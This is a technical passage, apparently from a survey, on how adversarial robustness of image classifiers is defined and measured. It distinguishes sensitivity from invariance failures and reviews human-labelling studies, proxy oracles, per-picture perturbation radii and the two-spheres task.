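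The condition g(x + δ) = g(x) was introduced to dispute earlier results that seemed to show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If g is the best possible rule for the data, it has the lowest ordinary error. It also has zero adversarial risk, because the condition excludes any perturbation that changes g's label. It therefore minimises any weighted sum of the two, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Without the condition, the argument also requires assuming that almost no input has a differently labelled point within ε.

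The drawback is that this definition misses invariance failures, as does the one by Muthukumar and colleagues. If a classifier still assigns the label 3 to a changed picture that people now see as a 5, its ordinary error rises only if the data contain such pictures, and its adversarial risk rises only if a correctly classified 5 also lies within ε.

### Splitting an exact-in-the-ball error

Suppose f classifies x correctly, so that f(x) = O(x) = a, and let x* be a point in the ball with f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Every such exact-in-the-ball error belongs to one of three cases.

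- If O(x*) = a, then f(x*) must differ from a. Only the model's label has changed, so this is a sensitivity failure.
- If O(x*) ≠ a and f(x*) = a, only the oracle's label has changed, so this is an invariance failure.
- If neither label is a, both have changed and they disagree with each other. This takes at least three classes, since with two classes both labels would have to be the one remaining class.

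The table applies the risks to a 3 that the model initially classifies correctly. It has no column for prediction change because that measure gives the same result as the constant-in-the-ball measure whenever the initial classification is correct.

| People's label for x* | Model's label for x* | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball | Suggala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No error | No error | No error |
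| 3 | 8 | Error | Error | Error |
| 5 | 3 | No error | Error | No error |
| 5 | 5 | Error | No error | No error |
| 5 | 8 | Error | Error | No error |

The constant and exact columns differ in opposite directions in the third and fourth rows. Robust error can therefore be higher or lower than exact-in-the-ball risk, so a published robust error is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the exact risk.

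Diochnos and colleagues describe Suggala and colleagues' definition as requiring f(x*) to differ from both O(x) and O(x*). This is equivalent to Suggala and colleagues' own wording when there are two classes, as in their setting. With ten digits, Diochnos and colleagues' version is weaker, because it would also count the last row.

When the exact measure is applied to pictures, the rates of the three kinds of error may add up to more than the total risk, because an input can have several kinds in its ball. The formula as written also counts an error for every ball that contains at least one unreadable picture, because no digit equals ⊥. Adding the condition O(x*) ≠ ⊥, as Tramèr and colleagues do in their definition of invariance examples, fixes this second problem.

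### One hundred altered pictures

In practice, a proxy oracle supplies the label for x*. An error goes uncounted when the model and the proxy make the same mistake, and a correct answer is counted as an error when the model's label matches the human label but the proxy's does not. Both require the proxy to be wrong, so on a fixed set of pictures, a proxy that disagrees with people on 10% of them can change a model's measured accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

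The most common proxy for human judgement is the original image's label, applied to every image within the permitted radius. In an invented example, an attacker alters 100 correctly classified digits, each within that radius, and ten people label each result. At least seven of the ten still give the original digit for 70 images, and at least seven agree on a new digit for 18. The remaining 12 have no settled label, because the panel split six to four on seven of them and the other five are illegible.

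Model A gives its original answer on all 100 pictures. Model B gives the panel's answer on the 88 settled pictures and its original answer on the other 12.

| Labels used for scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Panel's labels, settled pictures only | 70 of 88 | 88 of 88 |

By the original labels, Model A looks perfectly robust and Model B looks 18 points worse. By the panel's labels, Model B makes no mistakes and Model A has 18 invariance failures, about 20% of the settled pictures.

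How often the original label is wrong in real balls depends on the radius and on how the attacker searches. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* treats an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, and therefore safe. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions this for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It examines a defence that classifies each picture at several resolutions and combines the answers. Attacks within 8/255 that fooled this model "not infrequently" affected what people saw in a similar way. The note gives no count, so this is a reason to run a human study at that radius, but little more.

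*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) measures people's answers, but for much larger changes. When researchers used adversarially trained networks to design changes of ℓ2 size 30, about 90% of people's category reports no longer matched the starting picture. Changes designed with ordinary networks barely affected people. The radius alone therefore doesn't determine how reliable the original label is, since attacks on robust networks are more likely to find changes that affect people's answers. This complicates benchmarks, which use the original label to score attacks on robust networks.

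### Transformations and panels

Some changes preserve an image's label regardless of how far the result is from the original. Moving a digit two pixels to the left leaves it the same digit, although nearly every pixel along its outline may change. To find an image near an 8 that people would call a 3, Tramèr and colleagues apply small shifts and rotations to real 3s to bring each one closer to the 8.

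The method assumes that the transformation is mild enough to preserve the label. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it is a 9, and a proxy that kept the label 6 would count the correct answer as a sensitivity failure. When the transformation is mild enough, the main defect is that the method labels only the transformed picture, not the pictures between it and the original. In their ℓ0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues copy only some of the differing pixels from a transformed digit into an 8. This makes the change smaller, but the result is no longer a transformed real digit, so they have to ask people what it shows.

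A panel comes closest to the oracle, but a study still needs a rule for turning the panel's answers into one label. Tramèr and colleagues count a label as changed when more than 70% of the panel agree on a new one. A strict threshold makes invariance failures harder to establish. Suppose most of the panel chose a new digit for four of the seven split pictures above and the original digit for the other three. Under simple majority voting, Model A would have 22 failures in 95 pictures instead of 18 in 88. A study that counts every unsettled picture as an unsuccessful attack, instead of leaving it out of the total, will understate how often the label changed.

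The labels also depend on which answers people can choose. Borji includes a "cannot tell" option, which lets people report ⊥. Without one, a panel that must choose a digit will label images of static, and if enough people guess the same digit, some of these labels will pass the threshold. Borji's human pilot had only five participants.

### Distances, classifiers and generators as labellers

A learned perceptual distance compares two pictures by a trained network's internal activations instead of by their pixels. The best-known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Using it as a proxy for human judgement requires a threshold below which two pictures are assumed to share a label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, which later uses LPIPS in training, reports that how well this works depends heavily on the network. The distance did not separate altered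 pictures that keep their human label from those that change it when computed with a standard AlexNet, an early image classifier, but it did when computed with an adversarially trained network.

People can find two pictures very similar and still label them differently. A distance that always matched people's labels would place any 3 closer to every other 3 than to any 5. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such a distance would solve the classification task, because one could take a labelled example of each digit and give a new picture the label of its nearest example. A perfect perceptual distance is therefore at least as hard to build as a perfect classifier. An imperfect one can put a short stroke that changes the digit below the threshold, or put a harmless shift of the whole picture above it.

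A second classifier can also serve directly as the judge. Borji uses a separately trained network, a classifier of edge outlines, and CLIP (a model that matches pictures to text), and states that these are proxies, not human data. This method relies on the labeller and the tested model making different mistakes. If both learned the same shortcut from the same data, they will agree on a wrong answer and the score won't count it as an error. The extreme case is a model that serves as its own labeller. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* uses the trained model's own predictions on heavily altered pictures in place of the oracle's. This can work as a training signal, but a model tested against its own predictions would always score 100%.

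Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured how well robust classifiers predict people's answers on pictures that the classifiers are likely to get wrong. For each pair of four adversarially trained ImageNet models, they searched for pictures that the two models confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A pretrained image generator produced the candidates, and the search adjusted the generator's inputs rather than the pixels. This yielded 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two models' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

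On pictures made so that a given model and another would choose opposite labels, the four models matched individual participants' answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' low figures are partly a product of the design, because exactly one model in each pair agrees with any human answer, so the average over the four has to be about 50%. It is more informative that none of the four did noticeably better than the others, although people mostly agreed on what the pictures showed.

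A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These pictures are still harder than a random sample, since the search targeted models of the same general type. But attacks also target models, so a proxy oracle has to label pictures like these. If the oracle disagrees with people on about a third of them, it could change a robustness score by about 30 points.

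Training the substitute on people's answers makes it better at predicting their judgements. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated about 20,000 digit-like pictures near classifiers' decision boundaries and asked people which digit each one showed. Of 400 participants, 154 failed the built-in checks. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers, about six per picture. Further training on these answers improved the classifiers' accuracy in predicting held-out answers by about 20 percentage points, and accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits changed little for most of the networks.

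The study also compared how uncertain a model was about each picture with how much people disagreed about it. For one network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.08 before this training and 0.74 after it. An ordinary digit classifier's uncertainty is thus almost useless for finding the pictures that people dispute. The 0.74 was measured on pictures made by the same process as the training pictures, and an attacker who targeted the improved labeller might find new pictures on which it disagrees with people.

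Generators offer one more substitute, a likelihood score. Suppose a model of digits can draw clean pictures G(z) from codes z, and treats a real picture as a clean one plus independent noise with standard deviation σ at every pixel. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of x given the code z is

$$-\frac{\|x - G(z)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

One could accept x as a legible digit if its best match scores above some threshold, but this brings back ℓ2 distance and its faults. A high threshold would reject a 3 under a faint haze, although anyone can read it, so the test would miss a sensitivity failure if the classifier got that 3 wrong. Comparing scores between classes is safer, because haze lowers all of them by similar amounts. However, the few pixels that distinguish a 3 from a 5 may still affect the scores less than ordinary variation in handwriting elsewhere.

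Both recent studies use generators for a more limited purpose, to keep the search among pictures that people can name. Reznik and colleagues say that people label their pictures consistently, even though the pictures don't necessarily look natural. For close to 80% of the pictures in the study by Wei and colleagues, at least 80% of people's answers were one of the two intended digits. People often read the rest of the generator's pictures as something else.

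### Whether people form a single oracle

Writing O(x) with one value assumes that people agree and that viewing conditions don't matter. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) varied the conditions in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), each followed by ten brief flashes of high-contrast noise. In each session, people chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. To make the attacks, the researchers added a layer to ten networks that imitates the blurring of the eye, then perturbed each picture until the networks leaned towards the opposite class. The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, enough for people to notice.

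Noticeable noise might cause mistakes simply by making pictures harder to see, so a control condition used the same perturbations flipped upside down. This control changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. More people were less accurate with the attack than with the flipped control than the other way round:

| Choice | People less accurate with the attack than with the flipped control |
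|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 23 of 32 |

In a further condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", this time by up to 40 levels. In all three groups, people picked the targeted class more than half the time. A panel limited to a short list of answers can therefore give wrong labels, and here it would label an aeroplane as a dog.

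One can read these results as a sensitivity failure in which the hurried viewer is the classifier and the unhurried viewer is the oracle. Elsayed and colleagues take roughly this view. They score answers against the label people gave the unaltered photograph, assuming that the perturbation was too small to change the true class. This applies the original-label proxy to people. They invite readers to check the assumption by looking at the pictures, and add that anyone who tries to fool viewers without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

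Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In a version of the cat-or-dog task with 50 online participants, error rates were 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control. Unhurried viewers mostly kept the original label, which supports the 2018 assumption, but they made more errors with the attack than with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbations may have worked partly by hiding useful regions of the picture.

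Its main experiments used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and a different question. About 390 people in each experiment saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the version that looked more like a named class. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were more likely to choose the version perturbed towards the named class, as the networks did. Since their answers to the same pair of pictures changed with the class named, a difference in sharpness or general distortion can't explain the result.

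With changes of 2 levels, people in this experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels. So these perturbations shifted people's impressions but generally didn't change their labels. If a panel is already divided over a picture, the same perturbation might be enough to change the majority.

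*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives a more sceptical account of the agreement between people and networks. For images that networks label confidently, it found that people's agreement with those labels was weak and varied a great deal between participants and between images. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of answers. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues studied natural photographs with subtle changes, so both results can be true. Together they show how much a "human label" depends on the pictures and the answers offered.

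A set of proportions would describe the oracle more faithfully, with p_k(x) as the share of people who call x a k under stated conditions. O(x) is then the most common answer, or ⊥ if no answer is common enough. In the study by Reznik and colleagues, agreement between participants was 81.3%. If a share p of people chose the more popular of the two labels on every picture, two random people would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 81.3% agreement corresponds to p of about 0.9. Even a labeller that always gave the majority answer would then contradict about one person in ten.

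Some of this disagreement between people is stable. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on each participant's answers separately, which raised accuracy in predicting that person's other answers by about 5 percentage points on average, with gains for 241 of the 246 people. A person's answers would not help predict their other answers if the disagreements were only slips of attention. The researchers also used pairs of these personal models to generate digits that two particular people were meant to read differently, and succeeded more often than a random baseline. If one person reads a picture as a 5 and another reads it as a 3, a classifier that still answers 3 has an invariance failure by the first person's label and is correct by the second's.

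## The argument that one fixed radius cannot rule out both failures

Even if people agreed about every picture, so that O(x) always had a single value, robust error would still depend on the radius ε, because it is calculated by giving every picture in the ball the centre picture's label. Tramèr and colleagues argue that robust error therefore cannot rule out both failures at any single ε. If the radius is small, robust error misses sensitivity failures outside the ball. A large ball can include pictures that people would label differently from the centre, and robust error then rewards a classifier for the invariance failure of keeping the centre's label on them.

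### The smallest change that alters the label

The argument begins with a property called alignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for all inputs x, x₁ and x₂,

O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x) together imply dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

A distance is aligned with the labels if every picture is closer to all the pictures that share its label than to any picture that doesn't. On MNIST, ℓ∞ is misaligned because Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 are 0.76 apart, while that 4 is at distance 1 from any other 4 with full ink on a pixel that the first leaves blank.

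For an input x with label y, the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

Because of the ⊥, the change has to produce another digit.

Suppose each input is two numbers between 0 and 1. The oracle's label depends only on the first number, and is A if that number is below 0.5 and B otherwise. The input x = (0.2, 0.5) is an A. Under ℓ2 distance, the nearest B is x₂ = (0.5, 0.5), so ε*(x) = 0.3. The input x₁ = (0.2, 0.9) is also an A but is 0.4 away from x, so alignment fails at x.

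The table compares three classifiers on these inputs. The last two columns give the result of the robust-error test at x. A classifier passes if it outputs A for every point in the ball.

| The classifier answers B when | x₂ (truly B) | x₁ (truly A) | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number is at least 0.5 (the true rule) | B | A | Passes | Fails |
| First number is at least 0.5, or second is above 0.8 | B | B | Passes | Fails |
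| First number is at least 0.6 | A | A | Passes | Passes |

At radius 0.25, which is below ε*(x), the true rule and the second rule both pass the test, even though the second rule has a sensitivity failure at x₁. At radius 0.35, x₂ is inside the ball, so a classifier must call it A to pass. The true rule therefore fails, and the third rule passes despite its invariance failure at x₂.

Tramèr and colleagues group the boundary value ε = ε*(x) with the small radii, but it belongs with the large ones. Their ball includes its edge, so at a radius of exactly 0.3 it already contains x₂ and the true rule fails.

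The argument is stronger above ε*(x) than below it. Above ε*(x), a prediction that is constant over the ball must be wrong at x₂, which is an invariance failure. Below ε*(x), the training objective permits a sensitivity failure outside the ball but doesn't force one, and the true rule doesn't have one. The argument therefore shows that low robust error doesn't guarantee agreement with the oracle at any radius, and that it rules out agreement at large radii. It doesn't show that every classifier must have one failure or the other.

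### Lemma 4 and its proof

If misalignment causes the problem, an aligned distance should fix it. But according to Lemma 4 in the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier f with f(x) = O(x) for every input. The proof shows how to use either one to construct the other.

With an aligned distance, a classifier can label every digit correctly by storing one example of each of the ten digits and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. If the new picture is a 3, only the stored 3 shares its label, so the stored 3 is strictly closer to it than the other nine examples are, and the classifier returns 3. The same holds for every digit, however odd the stored example is. The published proof is longer and uses sequences of inputs, but the result follows directly from the definition. To recognise unreadable pictures too, the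 classifier can treat ⊥ as an eleventh class and store a picture of static as its example.

In the other direction, start with a perfect classifier f and define

dist(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise.

Any two pictures with the same label are at distance 0 and any two with different labels are at distance 1. Since 0 is less than 1, this distance is aligned.

"As hard as" means that anyone who has one of the two objects can build the other with almost no extra work. The lemma doesn't show that either is hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that "in general we cannot hope to have such a distance function", but this also assumes that perfect classifiers are out of reach, which is plausible for vision but isn't part of the proof.

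The second construction also shows that an aligned distance would be little help to a developer who lacked a good classifier. Under the 0-or-1 distance, a ball of radius 0.5 around a 3 contains every legible 3 and no legible image of any other digit. Training a model to be robust over that ball would mean training it to recognise all 3s, and computing the distance would already require a perfect classifier.

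*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* takes the lemma as a reason to keep using the ℓ∞ norm and to deal with the label changes inside ℓ∞ balls.

### What misalignment leaves open

Alignment is a much stronger condition than robust error requires, because it compares each picture with every other picture, however distant. Robust error at a given ε requires only that no picture within ε of a data point has a different valid label.

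A distance can satisfy the weaker condition and still be misaligned. In the example above, suppose the data contain only inputs whose first number is 0.1 or 0.9. Every label-changing perturbation then has size about 0.4 or more, so a ball of radius 0.2 never contains one, and the true rule has zero robust error at that radius. But ℓ2 is misaligned, because (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1) are both A and lie one unit apart, which is farther than either is from the nearest B.

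Lemma 4 therefore doesn't show that the balls used in practice contain label changes. Checking whether they do requires comparing the chosen ε with ε*(x) on actual images.

### The case that standard datasets are well separated

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) made a related comparison in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, with an encouraging result. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test picture to the nearest training picture of another class in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes).

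| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest training-to-training distance | Smallest test-to-training distance | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 7 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of the 73,257 pictures: two copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had a similar handful of exceptions.

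In every row, the distance is more than twice ε, so balls of radius ε around differently labelled pictures don't overlap. Yang and colleagues then prove that for r-separated data, some classifier is right on every example and keeps its answer throughout the ball of radius r. This classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose the classes are 0.737 apart and someone moves a 3 by 0.3. The result is at most 0.3 from the class of 3s and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.437 from every other class, so the answer is still 3. The same reasoning works for any change of less than half the separation.

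This matters because robust training usually lowers accuracy, and some researchers had thought the loss was unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 93.81% accuracy with ordinary training and 83.51% with adversarial training. They attribute the gap to the training methods, since the adversarially trained network reached 99.84% accuracy on its own training pictures. Dropout is a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding it to one robust training method raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%.

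The strongest form of the objection is that the usual radii are several times smaller than the distances between classes, classifiers with no robust error on these data provably exist, and much of the observed conflict comes from networks that fail to generalise. The test pictures support this too, since outside a few noisy cases none was close to a training picture of another class. Some should have been if pictures of different classes often came close together.

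### Why the gap between data points does not locate the label change

The oracle also labels the inputs between data points. Suppose the data contain only the numbers 0, labelled A, and 1, labelled B, while people would switch from A to B at 0.2. The classes are 1 apart, so the classifier of Yang and colleagues switches halfway, at 0.5. It is right on both data points and keeps its answer for any change smaller than 0.5, but it is wrong about every input from 0.2 up to 0.5. These inputs are all invariance examples relative to 0, where ε* is 0.2.

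In general, the nearest data point with a different label is itself a picture with a different label, so

ε*(x) ≤ the distance from x to the nearest differently labelled data point.

The measured separations are therefore upper bounds on ε*(x). A small separation would prove that a label change is close by, but there could be one close by even when the separation is large.

On MNIST, half the separation of 0.737 is about 0.37, so a classifier with no robust error on the training digits exists at ε = 0.3. But Tramèr and colleagues found that people give some digits a different label after changes of at most 0.3. The classifier that the theorem guarantees has an invariance failure on any training digit that can be changed this way. At ε = 0.4, even the training labels conflict, as with Goodfellow's 4 and 9.

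More data from the same source might not help. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black-and-white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite set of such digits might not include the altered images they made. A model can then fit the training labels at a radius above ε*(x), because no training image within that radius has a different label. If the model also does well on new test digits, they argue, the data must contain overly robust features, which predict the label without determining what people see.

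Yang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their theorem covers every picture that a data source can produce, but they measured only samples from it. They also warn that "the focus on curated benchmarks may lead to a false sense of security". Their result still refutes the claim that robust error and ordinary error must conflict on these datasets at the usual radii. It doesn't address invariance failures, because both errors compare predictions with dataset labels.

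### Letting the radius depend on the picture

Some inputs are closer to a label change than others. In the two-number example, ε* is 0.3 at (0.2, 0.5) but about 0.4 at (0.9, 0.5). A single safe radius has to stay below 0.3, so the second input gets less protection than it could have.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give each training picture its own radius εᵢ. After a warm-up period at one fixed radius, the algorithm attacks each picture at a radius slightly above its current εᵢ. If the model still classifies the picture correctly, the algorithm raises εᵢ. Otherwise it attacks at the current radius and lowers εᵢ if that attack also succeeds. It averages each update with the previous value so that the radius changes gradually. The model trains on unaltered versions of pictures it misclassifies without any attack.

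The table compares this with standard adversarial training. The attacks on CIFAR-10 have radius 8/255.

| Network and data | Training | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fixed radius | 83.20% | 42.36% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Own radius | 87.26% | 41.16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fixed radius | 50.99% | 49.11% at 8/255, 35.82% at 16/255 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Own radius | 62.71% | 54.63% at 8/255, 22.72% at 16/255 |

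The method raised accuracy on unaltered pictures in both cases. Its accuracy under attack fell slightly on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it fell by 13 points against the largest attacks.

Balaji and colleagues want the largest ball that contains no picture of another class, but their algorithm adjusts the radius by checking only whether the model's prediction changes. If the model wrongly keeps predicting 3 on pictures that people call 5, the attack fails and the radius grows, which reinforces the invariance failure. If the model is wrongly sensitive to harmless noise, the attack succeeds and the radius shrinks, so training does less to correct the sensitivity failure. They report that pictures with small radii often look ambiguous and those with large radii look clear, which suggests that the radii partly track human judgement. They support this with sample pictures, not a labelling study.

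Balaji and colleagues also justify their method by saying that balls of the usual size around CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes overlap, which makes the constraints of standard training impossible to satisfy. Measurements by Yang and colleagues contradict this for the pictures in the dataset. The closest training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, or about 54 brightness levels, so balls with a radius of 8 levels around them don't overlap. Balaji and colleagues' example is a bird whose ball contains deer pictures that aren't in the training set. If people really see deer in those pictures, then ε*(x) for the bird is much smaller than the gap between data points.

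Related methods also set the radius according to the model. One of them, MMA, uses the smallest perturbation that makes the model err. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training against strong attacks. The paper's own method gives larger perturbations to pictures on which the model is already robust. *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) uses the largest radius at which it can certify the model's prediction, up to a preset perceptual limit. This limit is the only part of the method based on human perception, and it is the same for every picture.

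### Radii taken from the data

Other researchers set the radius using labelled data instead of the model's predictions. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that even in theory, a small change in a fixed radius can have a large effect. If only a small share of the data lies within a distance r of an ideal classifier's boundary, the most robust classifier at radius r is also nearly as accurate as possible. But they construct well-separated data on which a slightly larger r makes the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

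They also show that a safe fixed radius can be too small for some points. Four data points lie at (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2), and the label depends on whether the second number is at least 1. The two points on the left are 0.2 apart, so no classifier can give both a radius above 0.1. The two on the right are 1.1 apart and could each have a radius of 0.55. A horizontal boundary at height 1 passes the test at radius 0.1 at all four points, although it runs needlessly close to (1, 0.9).

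They propose measuring the distance ρ(x) from each example x to the nearest example with a different label, and requiring the classifier's prediction to stay constant within c·ρ(x) of x. If c is at most ½, the balls of this radius around examples with different labels never overlap. For a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, they prove that training on extra points drawn from these balls preserves convergence to the correct labels, provided each input has one definite label.

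Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, also do without a fixed-radius ball. Their ideal classifier gives any input outside the data the label of the closest possible data point. Around each data point x, it must keep its answer throughout a region that contains every input closer to x than to any data point of the other class. They prove that this requirement does not reduce accuracy, and that no other choice of regions can be strictly larger around every data point without reducing it. Nearest-neighbour classifiers approach this ideal as the data grow, if the number of neighbours they use grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

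Both proposals account for unevenness in the data, but they infer where the label changes from the data alone. With c = ½, every MNIST training digit would get an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.37, which is above the 0.3 at which people relabel some digits. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions are larger still. In the example with data at 0 and 1, their region for 0 includes everything below 0.5, including the inputs from 0.2 to 0.5 that people label B. Making regions as large as the data allow is desirable only if people would give the same label throughout each region. A smaller c would reduce the risk of including inputs that people label differently, but choosing it requires human labels.

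### Giving different labels within one ball

Even a radius set exactly by ε*(x) would not cover every harmless change. In the two-number example, x₁ has the right label but lies farther from x than x₂ does, so no ball centred on x can include x₁ and exclude x₂. Unless a ball around some other data point covers x₁, a training method has to treat pictures at similar distances differently.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* does this on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255. Doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 had cut one standard method's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81.12% to 64.93%. The paper attributes the drop to contradictory training signals, such as a frog altered to look partly like a deer but still labelled "frog". Balls of radius 16/255 don't overlap on this dataset either, so the contradiction can't be with other training labels and must come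 from what people see or from what networks learn easily.

The new method trains normally up to three quarters of the maximum radius, then alternates between two kinds of altered picture. The first comes from an attack that is penalised for perceptual distance, which is meant to preserve the human label, and the model is trained to keep its answer. The second comes from an attack that can make any change within the ball, and the model is trained towards a blend of its predictions on the original and on a heavily altered version. This lets the model change its answer gradually, but the method still uses the model's own predictions in place of human judgements.

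Rauter and colleagues used human labels instead, because an earlier algorithm for making invariance examples had assigned some labels incorrectly. They trained a network on both sensitivity and invariance examples, and it became relatively robust to both, provided they mixed the two kinds during training instead of using one after the other.

### Theory from 2026

*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) avoids choosing a safe radius by restricting the direction of the change. In its model, the true label is a number that depends only on how far the input extends along one known direction. An adversary may move the input only at right angles to that direction, which leaves the label exactly unchanged however large the move. Sensitivity is the largest change in the predictor's output that such a move of a given size can cause. In the two-number example, the adversary could change only the second number,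 so x₁ would be a permitted attack at distance 0.4 and x₂ would not. The method requires a formula for the oracle, which nobody has for photographs. It also measures only one of the failures, since a predictor that always gives the same output has zero sensitivity.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that sensitivity failures arise because networks accept too many inputs as members of each class. They altered random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then estimated how many independent directions, or dimensions, the resulting pictures varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of a class varied in roughly 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close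 to almost any point. In a simplified model using ellipsoids, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from low to full. A picture of a dog would then need only a small change to enter the region that the network classifies as "cat".

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes had higher robust accuracy, so the networks that accept fewer strange pictures as cats are also harder to fool with small changes. This doesn't show that sensitivity and invariance failures fall together, because the strange pictures mostly resemble noise, to which people would give no label, so they aren't invariance examples under the 2020 definition. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues use natural photographs to represent the human class, but people would also recognise a cat under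 faint noise, which can vary in all 3,072 dimensions. The robust accuracies come from attacks at 8/255 scored against the original labels, so they don't count invariance failures.

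## Constructed tasks in which the true label is known

In a constructed task, the designer specifies the rule that gives each input its label. Anyone can therefore calculate ε*(x) and the true label of an altered input without a panel of labellers or other proxy. Any disagreement between the classifier and the rule is a real error.

### A classifier that never changes its answer

Jacobsen and colleagues begin with a constant classifier, such as a program that answers 3 to every picture. It has no sensitivity examples at any radius, because its prediction never changes. With no limit on the size of the change, every legible digit other than a 3 is an invariance example relative to every 3. If the change can be at most ε, each image x of a 3 has an invariance example once ε reaches ε*(x).

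With ten equally common digits, this classifier has a robust error of 90% at every radius. The undefended MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, with a robust error of 100%, although it classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the usual debate about accuracy and robustness should cover accuracy, sensitivity and invariance.

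A linear model can have any mixture of the two failures. If a model uses only the first of two relevant inputs, scaling down its output makes it less sensitive to that input, but it still does not respond to the second.

### Two spheres

A constant classifier is useless, so it can't show whether an accurate model might have the same problem. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proposed a task that models can do almost perfectly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, and each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They chose 1.3 arbitrarily.

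Even when the true labels are known, points that are close in ℓ2 distance can have different labels. In 500 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so two random points on the outer sphere, which has radius 1.3, are about 1.3 × √2 = 1.84 apart. A random point on the outer sphere and a random point on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, are only about √(1² + 1.3²) = 1.64 apart. As *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example therefore fails on the outer sphere.

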